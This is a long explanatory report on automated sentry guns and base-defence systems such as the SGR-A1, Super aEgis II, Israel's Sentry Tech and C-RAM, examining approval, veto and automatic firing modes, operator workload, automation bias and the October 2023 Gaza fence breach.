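# Autonomous sentry guns and base-defence systems: human oversight when one operator monitors many automated weapons

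## What automated base defences do and what is left to a person

An automated base defence is a group of sensors and weapons that guards a fixed place, such as an airfield or a stretch of border, and uses software for most of the work of finding and aiming at targets. Its weapons may include sentry guns (fixed guns that detect, track and aim by themselves, and fire either on a person's command or automatically), guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rounds, and drones. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, an American system of the Second World War, and counts at least 89 countries with such defences. The survey identified only three models of sentry gun for use against people, from Israel and South Korea.

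Each gun once had its own crew, but armies now want one person at a console to oversee several guns, and perhaps some drones as well. That person is the operator, who approves, vetoes or monitors engagements. An engagement is one complete use of a weapon against one target, from detection to the assessment of the result. The commander, who ranks above the operator, sets the limits within which operators and weapons may fire and answers for their use. At a small post, one person may do both jobs.

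### One engagement, step by step

An ordinary base, invented here as an example, has a few kilometres of fence, a radar on a mast, thermal cameras, four guns in turrets, a rack of small drones and a control room with one operator on the night shift. This mix of equipment follows common advice. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* describes a US task force's handbook on countering drones. In the handbook, the task force's director writes that no single technology resolves the threat and recommends layers of defence. In this example, something moves outside the fence at two in the morning.

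The first step is detection, in which radar emits radio signals and picks up their reflections while software searches camera images for heat and motion. People are bad at keeping watch through a long night. SIPRI concluded that sentry guns, as armies then used them, were closer to armed surveillance systems than to robot soldiers.

The software then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and supposed identity. Every later step relies on that identity, which may be wrong.

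Identification is harder. Air-defence software mostly works from path and speed. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the defended point, and whether its speed falls between two limits that users can adjust. It engages only objects that meet all three conditions. Larger missile defences add a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but a missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian aircraft so that the software can mark out zones where firing is safe. These methods establish that an object behaves like a threat, which is usually enough for a rocket but not nearly enough for a person at a fence. The sentry guns in SIPRI's survey recognised people chiefly by heat and movement and could not tell a civilian from a soldier. The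 World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises the same research, adds that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Image recognition has improved a good deal since 2017, but a clearer image still does not show why someone is walking towards a fence.

Software also does much of the next step, deciding whether to fire and at which target first. Close-range guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, calculates where a rocket will land and whether it warrants an interceptor. So even where a person makes the final decision, software has often already determined which targets appear on the screen and in what order.

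Computers handle the mechanics of firing, which include pointing the barrel and allowing for the target's movement. The next step is to assess whether the shot hit, whether the object is still coming, and whether to fire again. Radar can show that a track has vanished, but finding out who or what was being tracked may require another look. In an exercise at Fort Knox in October 2026, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sent one of four robot vehicles over a ridge to take that second look. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a human operator had to approve any shot.

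That division of labour is becoming common. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Marines have chosen a machine-gun turret that automatically detects, tracks and aims at drones, then presents the target to an operator, who approves the fire. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* objects that this reduces human oversight to a single decision, which the operator may make under pressure and based largely on the software's interpretation of the scene. The manufacturer, Allen Control Systems, replies that its software protections prevent the gun from engaging people without human oversight, a claim compatible with TechSpot's objection.

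### Approval, veto and automatic fire

One South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, has all three of the relevant settings. Its maker, DODAAM, first designed it to carry out the whole sequence alone, including a spoken warning to the person it was targeting. According to SIPRI, the company added safeguards after prospective customers worried about mistakes.

An automated gun uses the same barrel, cameras and recognition software in each of three modes, which differ in the person's role. In approval mode (often called "human in the loop"), the gun fires only after a person approves the shot. On the Super aEgis II, the operator enters a password to unlock the firing mechanism and then gives a manual command to shoot. In veto mode ("human on the loop"), the gun fires unless a person stops it in time. In fully automatic mode ("human out of the loop"), it fires with nobody supervising at that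 moment.

Approval mode and veto mode differ most clearly when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of a phone call or several other alarms. In approval mode the gun does not fire and a real attacker may get through, whereas in veto mode it fires and may hit someone who is not an attacker. Because an overloaded operator can cause either failure depending on the mode, the number of weapons per person cannot be discussed without specifying the mode. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces, makes the same distinction. It includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input.

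Even when a gun fires fully automatically, people have decided beforehand where it stands, what it may treat as a target and when to switch it on. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the result as a period after deployment in which the weapon can apply force without direct human approval. The length of that period matters because a commander who switches a gun to automatic for ninety seconds, while rockets are in the air, knows roughly what it will encounter, whereas one who leaves it on for a month does not.

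DODAAM has said that all its customers keep the gun in approval mode. This is the seller's own claim, and a customer could change the setting before any outsider found out. SIPRI assumed that veto mode was standard for close-range missile defences, because they are the last barrier before impact.

### People and incoming objects

Guns that shoot at mortar rounds differ from guns that shoot at people, first in the time available, and treating them as one kind of thing causes much confusion. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a human-sized target at three kilometres in daylight, and a person walking at five kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to cover that distance. The Rapier, Britain's main air-defence missile in 2017, took six seconds from detection to launch. Small drones fall in between. Bullfrog's effective range is 800 metres, which a drone at 100 kilometres an hour crosses in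 about 29 seconds. These differences are tendencies, and an operator would have far less than 36 minutes to respond to a gunman who stepped out of a ditch beside the fence.

Unlike an incoming shell, a person may be lost, be fourteen years old or surrender. They may surrender after the operator has decided to fire but before the gun shoots. One Korean gun can reportedly recognise raised arms, the most obvious gesture of surrender, but this does not cover a wounded man lying still.

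The consequences of error also differ. Firing at a false radar echo wastes ammunition and scatters falling metal, while firing at the wrong person kills someone. This helps explain why early defences against projectiles raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns, as PAX notes. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, describes further restraints on the older systems, which mostly stood in one place, close to their operator, and had fixed descriptions of what counted as a target.

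The division between objects and people depends on how a weapon is used, though, and the same weapon can be used against both. Bullfrog's maker sells it as a defence against drones, but TechSpot describes company footage in which the gun switches from flying objects to targets on the ground. Counter-mortar drones can intercept mortar rounds or strike the team firing them. An object on a radar screen may also be an aircraft with passengers. The land version of the Phalanx, part of a C-RAM defence (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship version can also fire at small boats. SIPRI attributes this restriction to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

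### How engagements go wrong

A wrongful engagement is fire at a person or object that should not have been attacked. A missed threat is a real attack that the defence fails to engage. With the same sensors, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If a crew widens the range of target speeds that the Phalanx will engage, the gun will catch more unusual missiles but also fire at more things that are not missiles. Better sensors reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it, and the right balance depends on what the gun is firing at. A commander may reasonably accept many wasted bursts to stop one mortar round, but nobody could defend the same ratio when the targets are people.

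Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to approve a bad target because the screen shows it as hostile, or to overlook a real intruder because no alarm has sounded. The bias gets worse when the system is reliable. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who supervise a highly reliable system for a long time grow less attentive and less sensitive to abnormal signals, until they appear to supervise but have given up independent judgment. The risk is especially high at a base where operators see one real attack a year and hundreds of correct "nothing there" reports a night.

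### Why one person for many weapons

The most obvious reason to automate guard duty is a shortage of soldiers. South Korea has about 450,000 people on active duty against the 500,000 it considers necessary for wartime mobilisation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea looks to outsource military base security to private firms*. Yun (2026), in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*, reported the defence minister's plan to cut the guards along the border with North Korea from about 22,000 to roughly 6,000. The others would move to rear bases and come forward in an emergency. If the smaller force watches the same line, each guard will cover three to four times as much of it. The army plans to have an AI-based control system for guard operations by 2033 and to complete the reduction by 2040, with walking robots, attack drones and fixed remote-fire systems filling the gaps,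 according to VOA's *한국 육군, GOP 경비여단 창설 계획. 최전방 경계작전 일원화 위해*. Yun also reports that critics of the plan doubt technology can fully make up for the missing troops.

Russian commentators make the same calculation for single guns. Lenta.ru's *Названы преимущества умных турелей для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) repeats a Telegram channel's claim that an AI-guided anti-drone turret replaces a crew of three or four with one operator, who need only check the data and permit fire. The claim is thin evidence of performance, but it fairly states the motive for automation.

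Safety is the second reason. In October 2026, South Korea's army showed drones and robots advancing ahead of its infantry. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) says this approach is meant to reduce soldiers' exposure to danger. Ukraine has used it in combat. TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* describes a remote-controlled machine-gun robot that held a road junction for 45 days in 2025, under operators who could sit up to ten kilometres away. The robot left its post every two days so that a crew could recharge and reload it. Ukrainian forces remained unwilling to automate target selection where civilians and soldiers mix. The case shows that a gun can hold ground without a soldier beside it, but leaves open whether one person can run ten of them.

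Shortage and safety are reasons to use fewer people and keep them further away, but speed is a reason not to wait for a person at all. Russia's S-400 air-defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 at once, which no crew could match by hand. Some defences on tanks must react so quickly that human approval is impossible. An army that adopts approval mode loses some of the speed that automation provides.

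### When a person is still deciding

The central question is when a person who is formally in charge still makes a decision, since being present does not guarantee it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight fails when people stay in the process but must move too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over checking. It cites Bode and Watts, two scholars of autonomous weapons, on the danger that the "human in the loop" becomes a rubber stamp.

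*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control of cyber weapons on five criteria: whether the state deploying a weapon understands it, can predict its actions, can override them, has time to intervene, and can audit decisions afterwards. The paper found no published basis for weighting the criteria, so any total score is somewhat arbitrary, but they also work well as a checklist for automated guns. On the invented base, a stop button that works only while one cable is intact would get half the marks for override under the paper's scheme. Adding a fifth and a sixth gun does not affect the button, but it gives the operator less time for each target.

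*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control", in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, with "meaningful human command", partly because direct control tends to limit the autonomy that makes the machine useful. The proposal has some merit, since the limits a commander sets may shape an engagement more than the operator's final click does. But a commander who sets those limits hours in advance has not seen the particular person who later reaches the fence. This is the main problem when the targets are people, though it hardly matters for incoming rockets.

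Records of deployed weapons show what armies have bought and which operating modes exist. SIPRI found too little public information on rules of engagement for a detailed comparison, and much of what is available comes from manufacturers. Technical accounts of the networks that connect sensors to guns show where a person could step in, but reveal little about how often anyone does. Calculation can identify workloads that one operator could not handle, but not whether operators use the time they have well. For example, if ten targets arrive within one minute and each needs twenty seconds of attention, one operator cannot judge them all, however well trained.

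In experiments, researchers know the right answers and can count mistakes. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, although the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. However, mistakes in an experiment do not kill anyone, so participants do not face the fear that operators feel in combat. Accident investigators study real weapons used under that fear, but they cannot supply an error rate because they examine only engagements that went wrong. They do not always blame the machine. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had accurately reported as climbing.

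What a decision to kill someone requires is a moral question that no measurement can settle, though surveys can show what soldiers and the public believe about it. Law and military rules set out what states require of operators and commanders, but whether one operator with six guns can meet those requirements is a factual question.

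## Sentry guns aimed at people in Korea and Gaza

The three sentry guns that SIPRI found for use against people were all originally intended to guard borders. South Korea wanted guns to cover the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide and 250 long that has separated it from North Korea since the armistice of 1953. Israel wanted them for its fence around the Gaza Strip. Each gun has daylight cameras and infrared ones, which form an image from heat, and can detect a person automatically. The guns differ in what happens after they detect someone, and published accounts of this often contradict each other.

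### Samsung's SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean arms maker, completed the SGR-A1 in 2006. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a gun with three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. It can detect a person about 3.2 kilometres away by day and half that distance at night, but its light machine gun reaches only 800 metres. Someone walking towards it at five kilometres an hour would be on camera for almost half an hour in daylight before coming within range, and for about ten minutes at night. An operator watching only that person could use the time to look closely, speak to them and call a superior.

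The gun can give a spoken warning. According to SIPRI, it operates automatically only until it sends an alert. The operator then takes control, talks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

It is harder to establish where the SGR-A1 has been installed. South Korea halted a plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an unsourced article on a military news site, attributes the decision to sensors that could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops. The army tried again in 2010. Engadget, a technology news site, reported a trial in the DMZ of two robots armed with machine guns and grenade launchers, and StrategyPage (2010) described new unmanned towers with machine guns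 along the zone.

SIPRI, by contrast, says that neither Korean gun has ever stood inside the DMZ, because the armistice forbids weapons there. It also says that the army tested the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the gun had left service by 2017. Both accounts could be true if the guns stood just south of the zone and reporters used "DMZ" loosely. From there, a gun with a range of 800 metres would cover less than half of the two kilometres to the line that divides the Koreas.

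StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) is weak evidence of what stands on the DMZ today. It still calls the towers "new", but it repeats whole sentences from the 2010 article, including one that dates the last North Korean incursions to "four years ago".

### Whether the SGR-A1 can fire without approval

Velez-Green believes that the SGR-A1 can operate in veto mode, selecting and engaging targets unless an operator stops it. His first piece of evidence is a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's development team, to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could decide. This is weak evidence, since an engineer who had left automatic fire out of the design might explain the choice in the same way. The abstract of Kumagai's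 *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007), an article in the institute's magazine, is also unclear, because it says that the robot can fire its machine gun "if necessary" without specifying who judges the necessity.

Velez-Green also cites descriptions of an automatic mode by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, by several news outlets and in a university report for the US Office of Naval Research. Agreement among secondary accounts is weak evidence unless at least one author examined the gun or its software, and Velez-Green does not claim that any did.

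Samsung denied that its sentry guns could fire automatically. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not fire that way. Samsung had a motive to say so. Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, noted that the South Koreans had received a lot of bad press about killer robots on their border, and Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode if one existed. He is probably right, so the denial is not evidence either way.

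A caption by Human Rights Watch (2012) is stronger evidence, because the organisation opposes such weapons and had every reason to stress the gun's independence. The caption calls the robot "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" but describes it as firing if a human grants the command. Engadget's report on the 2010 trial also says humans controlled the guns. The guns were therefore most likely used in approval mode. It is unclear whether the software also had an unused automatic mode. An outsider could hardly tell by looking, since a gun that already aims by itself needs only a signal to the trigger. None of these accounts describes an SGR-A1 shooting at a real intruder in either mode.

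Velez-Green favours veto mode because he thinks a faster defence would deter North Korea. He points out that people have difficulty controlling several systems at once even outside combat, and that attackers who crossed at several places at the same time could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot. The half hour of warning that a lone walker gives does not solve this problem, because an operator facing twenty people approaching four guns would have to divide that time among them.

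### DODAAM's Super aEgis II

The Super aEgis II, completed in 2010, is less open to dispute because its maker designed it to fire by itself. Army Guide's catalogue entry, *Super aEgis II Robot*, lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the turret's features. The turret carries a thermal camera, a colour camera with thirtyfold zoom, a laser for illumination and another for measuring distance. Its usual weapon is a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, but the catalogue also lists a grenade launcher and portable anti-aircraft missiles as options.

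The catalogue lists a detection range of three kilometres by day and 2.2 at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* treats three kilometres as the range at which the gun can both detect and fire at people, but detecting a human shape is much easier than deciding what to do about it. DODAAM designed the gun's speech interface to question people as well as warn them.

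The best-known facts about the gun's use come from a single article, which Simon Parkin wrote for the BBC in 2015. It is SIPRI's source for why customers asked for safeguards and for the gun's export to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and some critical infrastructure. SIPRI also relies on it for DODAAM's statement that every customer keeps the gun in approval mode.

Even customers who wanted an automatic gun did not trust it to choose its targets. DODAAM added a password for them, but it may provide less control than it appears to. If an operator enters it at the start of a shift, it keeps unauthorized people from using the gun but doesn't require a decision about any particular target. The operator makes a judgment about a person only later, when giving the command to shoot.

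IEEE Spectrum mentions reported tests of the gun in the DMZ, which are hard to reconcile with SIPRI's interpretation of the armistice. SIPRI also notes an allegation that South Korean troops used a vehicle-mounted version in combat in Iraq, but found very little public information about it.

### Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence

Israel's Sentry Tech is the only one of the three with a public record of killing people. Rafael, a government-owned arms company, makes it, and Israeli soldiers call it Roeh-Yoreh, or "Spot and Shoot". According to StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008), troops in vehicles used to patrol most of the 51-kilometre border, and attackers killed some of them every year. The army therefore replaced many of these patrols with unmanned armoured towers about four and a half metres tall, each with a machine gun concealed in a shelter at the top.

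Reports differ on the gun's calibre. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives it as 7.62 millimetres, while India TV's *Israel deploys robot snipers on Gaza border* gives it as 12.7 millimetres. The army may have used both. According to India TV, optical fibre links the guns and their long-range cameras to a command network, which can also draw on ground sensors, aircraft and drones. SIPRI gives no detection range for the system.

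In 2010, The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* described female soldiers aged 19 and 20 operating the guns from a distant operations room, each with a monitor and a joystick. They watched for anyone suspicious approaching the fence and fired if an officer authorised it. Microphones on the towers let them hear the shot. The army had first used the system only for surveillance and later allowed operators to fire.

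The Israeli army admitted killing at least two Palestinians with the guns in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence. It refused to say how many people the guns had killed in total, but Israeli media believed the number was several dozen. Harris (2016), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, found much the same arrangement six years later. Soldiers in an observation room controlled a fixed camera and a machine gun at one spot on the fence.

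As these reporters describe it, Sentry Tech ran in approval mode, with two people involved in each shot. The National reports a tower every few hundred metres. At a spacing of 500 metres, the whole border would need about 100 guns, but the article does not give the number of soldiers on shift, the number of guns each controlled, or the time an officer took to approve a shot. Even a known delay would be hard to interpret, because an officer who takes thirty seconds to answer may be examining the picture or finishing another call.

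The officer's approval also works as a check only if the officer looks at the evidence independently. An officer who hears only the operator's description will usually repeat any mistake the operator has made.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through the Gaza fence in at least 14 places. *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023* (Page, 2025) reconstructs the attack from video, official statements and press reports, because no detailed official account had yet appeared. A barrage of about 2,500 rockets began at roughly 6.20 a.m. Around the same time, small commercial drones dropped explosives on observation and communication towers, disabling the sensors and remotely operated guns in some of them. Snipers shot at cameras along the border. Drones struck four of the five army posts seen under attack in video footage. CTech, an Israeli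 business news site, also reports that armed drones attacked the remotely controlled firing positions.

Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes an army inquiry into the fall of the Nahal Oz base, where lookouts watched the border. One lookout reported the first group of attackers at 6.31, before they had breached the fence. Two others reported an explosion at the fence at 6.33 and a new breach at 6.38. They tried to get mortar fire on the breach from a nearby outpost, but communications problems and fighting at the outpost prevented it. The lookouts kept reporting accurately by radio as the attackers drove towards them, so detection and tracking still worked after most means of stopping the attackers had gone.

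Nahal Oz stood a few hundred metres from the border, and by 7.08 more than 40 attackers had broken through its defences. Around noon they set fire to the command post. Fifty-three soldiers from the base died, 16 of them lookouts. Remote control had taken soldiers out of the towers on the fence, but it had gathered many of the lookouts in a room that attackers could reach on foot. An enemy could also destroy the remotely operated guns from a distance, according to an analysis from the Middle East Institute in Washington.

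The guns were only one part of this very large failure to detect a threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that Israel's army and its domestic security service blamed their intelligence failure on relying on technology at the expense of people. At Nahal Oz, only one sentry guarded the base, the watchtowers were empty, and the towers' machine guns were locked in a storeroom.

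Still, the attack exposes a risk in any plan to give one operator many guns. Ten guns that depend on one control room can all fail together, which is unlikely with ten soldiers in separate towers. In approval mode, guns that lose contact with the control room stop firing. An army could set them to switch to automatic fire instead, but they would then switch at the most confused moment, when soldiers, residents and attackers may all be near the fence.

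### What the cameras cannot establish

At three kilometres, a person 1.7 metres tall looks as big as a 1.7-millimetre seed three metres away. A thirtyfold zoom makes that person appear 100 metres away, if the light is good and the air is clear. With a better camera, an operator may see posture, clothing and perhaps an object in the hands. But most of the facts that should decide whether to shoot are not visible.

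Whether someone is a civilian depends on who they are and what part, if any, they are taking in the fighting. SIPRI passed on two claims about the Super aEgis II that would bring the gun closer to recognising civilians. The first is that it can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. If this works, it identifies a danger, but most armed attackers do not wear explosives. The second is that DODAAM was developing software to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform. Such software would classify a North Korean soldier who walks south to defect as a foe, since he wears the same uniform as an infiltrator. It would also have failed to identify the Hamas fighters who, Page reports, approached the border dressed as farmers to check for patrols.

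According to Velez-Green, the SGR-A1 can recognise that a person is surrendering when they drop a weapon and raise both hands. A photograph that Human Rights Watch published shows a test of this, with a surrendering enemy soldier in front of the gun. Such a demonstration shows that the software can match a clear gesture in view of the camera, but not how often it fails at 800 metres in fog, or when someone has a broken arm, is carrying a child or never had a weapon to drop. The spoken warning has similar limits, because it protects only people who can hear it, understand the language and work out what to do.

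On a thermal camera, someone lying still could be wounded, asleep or hiding with a rifle. A person who has been hit but keeps crawling still produces the heat and movement that the gun uses to detect people.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish, and people do it badly too. An Israeli soldier told Harris that one man near the fence was a "Hamasnik", a member of Hamas. The soldier may have had intelligence about him or may have been guessing, but the image alone could not have shown whether the man belonged to Hamas. The Middle East Institute's analysis cites early information that, before the 2023 attack, Hamas members did not move along the border in ways that would have made human observers suspicious.

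People can, however, use knowledge that isn't in the image. Ynetnews reports that during the fighting at Nahal Oz, helicopter pilots recognised a military vehicle that attackers had stolen from the base, but held their fire because they suspected it contained kidnapped soldiers. Software that recognised a stolen vehicle full of attackers would have classed it as a good target. The pilots made a better decision because they considered who else might be inside, and that kind of thinking takes time.

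### Whether everyone in a closed zone is hostile

An army whose guns cannot tell who someone is can close a strip of land and treat everyone in it as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this approach for the DMZ. He argues that anyone within range of the gun is presumably a combatant, because the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians and most North Korean refugees travel through China instead. He reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 on that assumption. He also accepts that the same rule would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where few of those who cross are military threats.

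His argument shows that few civilians enter the DMZ. But how often the rule is wrong about a person in front of the gun depends on the share of entrants who are civilians, which can be high even when the number is tiny. Suppose that three defectors and one infiltrator cross in a year, each on a different day. No defector crosses on 362 of the 365 days, yet the rule is wrong about three of the four people who cross.

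StrategyPage's reports give some idea of who actually crosses the border. The 2010 article mentions two North Korean incursions in 2006 and only one later crossing, by a South Korean criminal who fled north in 2009 to escape arrest. The 2026 article adds that commanders wanted to avoid further embarrassment over defectors who had walked across at night without anyone on the southern side noticing. These are anecdotes rather than a count, but they show that the assumption is false as a general rule. The 2007 test raises a further problem, because sensors that miss refugees cannot confirm that a zone is empty.

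The assumption fits Gaza even less well, because people live and work close to the fence. Attackers have dressed as farmers, which suggests that farmers do go there. In 2010, according to The National, the Israeli army enforced an unmarked closed strip up to 300 metres deep, and many people criticised it for firing on civilians who entered. Without markings, a lost person could enter the strip without knowing it.

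The boundary also moved. Ynetnews' *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through* reports an army inquiry's finding that the strip, once a kilometre wide, had shrunk to 100 metres through ceasefire agreements in the decade before the 2023 attack. A farmer 250 metres from the fence could therefore have gone from presumed enemy to ordinary civilian without changing what he did. The inquiry treated the narrower strip as one reason the attack succeeded. An army has an obvious reason to want a wide strip, because an operator who gives every apparent farmer the benefit of the doubt will sometimes let an attacker through.

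Requiring a person to approve each shot does not necessarily correct the assumption. On Democracy Now! in 2025, the journalist Meron Rapoport described soldiers' testimony that the army draws a line inside Gaza and shoots anyone who crosses it. He was not talking about sentry guns, but a sentry gun operator with those orders would have little to decide except whether someone had crossed the line, which the software can measure more accurately. The gun would then work much like a landmine, even though approval mode satisfied every formal test.

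The assumption matters even more in veto mode. Velez-Green proposes two ways to stop a gun that is shooting the wrong people: a kill signal from the operator's post and a switch on the gun. He concedes that neither would probably save the first victims, because the operator could hardly foresee the mistake.

### What armies have not published

Military secrecy and the makers' commercial interests affect almost all the available evidence about these guns. DODAAM advertised automatic fire while Samsung denied that its gun had it, so DODAAM had reason to overstate its gun's autonomy and Samsung had reason to understate it. A catalogue is decent evidence that a feature exists, but poor evidence that it works. The South Korean and Israeli armies know far more about the guns but have released little of it.

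The Israeli newspaper Haaretz, as quoted by The National, reported that no operator had failed to shoot a person whom the army considered "incriminated". This shows that operators were willing to fire, but not that they had identified the right people. The share of requests to shoot that officers refused would be more useful. A refusal rate of one in five, for example, would mean that review by a second person was clearly preventing some shootings. If officers never refused, either operators asked only in clear cases or approval had become a formality, and only recordings of individual engagements could show which.

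According to most public accounts, armies with guns that can find and aim at people on their own have still required a human command before firing. To learn whether the person giving that command had time to judge, an investigator would need to know how many guns were on each screen and how long passed between each request to fire and the answer.

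## Automated defence against mortars, rockets and drones

Armies have published little about how long an operator takes to judge a person at a fence, but an operator facing a mortar bomb has at most a minute before it lands. Weapons that shoot down mortar bombs, and related larger air defences, are far more common than sentry guns. SIPRI found that 63 countries had deployed more than one type of automatic air defence, and that the United States had produced 11 types and Russia eight. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counts at least 30 countries, but it includes only those whose defences can fire under supervision, without waiting for approval, when an attack on a base or vehicle comes too fast for a person to respond.

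### How C-RAM works

C-RAM is made mostly of equipment the American armed forces already owned. According to the U.S. Army's 2012 handbook entry *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, it combines two kinds of radar that find shells in flight, an air-defence command system, wireless alarms and a land-based version of the Phalanx gun. Some bases added microphones that pick up the sound of a mortar firing.

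Each radar return gives the mortar bomb's position at one instant. After several returns, software can fit a curve to these positions, because the bomb has no engine and its path depends almost entirely on its speed, its direction, gravity and the air. The software can then extend the curve forward to find where the bomb will land and backward to find where it was fired from. The defenders may use the firing position to attack whoever fired it.

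If the bomb is heading for the base, alarms sound in the threatened area. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) describes a loud alarm and a voice repeating "incoming", which give soldiers a few seconds to take cover. A false alarm does them little harm, so the army can sound the alarm on weaker evidence than it would want before firing a gun.

The gun needs a further check to avoid hitting helicopters and transport planes over a busy base. SIPRI notes that close-range guns seldom have the radio query that larger missile defences use to identify friendly aircraft. C-RAM instead uses a separate radar to track aircraft, and its software holds fire when shells could endanger a friendly one. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) quotes the programme's director as saying that the system had automatically aborted some engagements for this reason,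 though he did not say how many. The software aborted them without an operator's decision, each time removing the risk to an aircraft but letting a possible attack through.

The gun has six barrels, fires 75 shells a second and is effective to about two kilometres, so a three-second burst fires about 225 shells. Shells that miss can fall into the sea when a ship fires them, but on land they would fall on people living nearby, so the army uses explosive shells that destroy themselves after about 2.3 kilometres. Kenney says this reduces injuries on the ground, but fragments of the shells and of the bomb still fall, so the alarm also helps protect people on the base from those fragments.

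### The record since 2005

American commanders in Iraq urgently requested the system in June 2004 because insurgents were shelling their bases. The Pentagon test office's review for 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, dates the first warning equipment in Iraq to February 2005 and the first gun to May. The gun shot down its first mortar round in March 2006. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009) describes this as the first combat interception by any Phalanx, a gun carried on American warships since 1980. The case for the gun's automatic mode had previously rested on tests.

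The 100th interception came in late March 2008, so the guns averaged about one a week. Rider also reports more than 1,500 warnings since July 2005. The ratio of interceptions to warnings, about one to fifteen, is not a success rate, because most bases with alarms had no gun. By March 2009, 15 bases had the warning equipment and only three had guns, and Bloodsworth (2010), in *C-RAM*, gives the same numbers a year later. A warning may also cover several rounds, or rounds that were going to miss.

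Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many incoming rounds the guns fired at. The army has had the means to work this out. Bloodsworth describes a team on duty day and night that analysed every attack, including the failures, and normally finished with major ones within 24 hours. The test office called the system very effective in reducing casualties but published no casualty figures. It also observed that crews used improvised organisation and tactics. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman highlights accomplishments on contractor-operated C-RAM task order* reports a claim by the company that integrates the system that C-RAM's warnings had saved hundreds of lives. The claim is plausible, but it concerns the alarms, not the guns.

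One later engagement shows how hard it is to judge C-RAM's performance from a raw count of interceptions. In August 2021, on the last day of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, five rockets were fired at Kabul airport. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM shot down one, three landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without doing harm. The gun stopped one of two rockets if the software correctly ignored the three that were going to miss, but only one of five if it fired at them all.

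C-RAM was once limited to incoming projectiles, but American forces have also used it to protect their embassy in Baghdad from small drones, according to Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter drone role against Iranian drone attack*. The article relies on unnamed defence sources and says official details are limited.

### What the operator approves

Kenney writes that a human operator certifies the target before the gun fires, which sounds like approval mode. Bloodsworth's diagram of the network shows a "Fire Permit" message going from the command system to the gun, but he does not explain whether a permit covers one round or a period of time. If a permit lasts for a minute during a barrage, the operator approves firing at the first bomb and only watches the rest, which is in effect veto mode. SIPRI assumed veto mode for close-range guns, but found that with larger systems such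 as Patriot and Iron Dome the choice of mode depended on the kind of threat and how close it was.

In either mode, the operator only has to judge whether the track is really an incoming round and whether anything friendly is in the way. The gun has an infrared camera, but a half-metre mortar bomb two kilometres away looks as big as a one-millimetre grain at four metres, so the operator will see at most a warm dot. A helicopter would show up clearly, and spotting one in the line of fire is probably the most useful thing a person can do in the time available.

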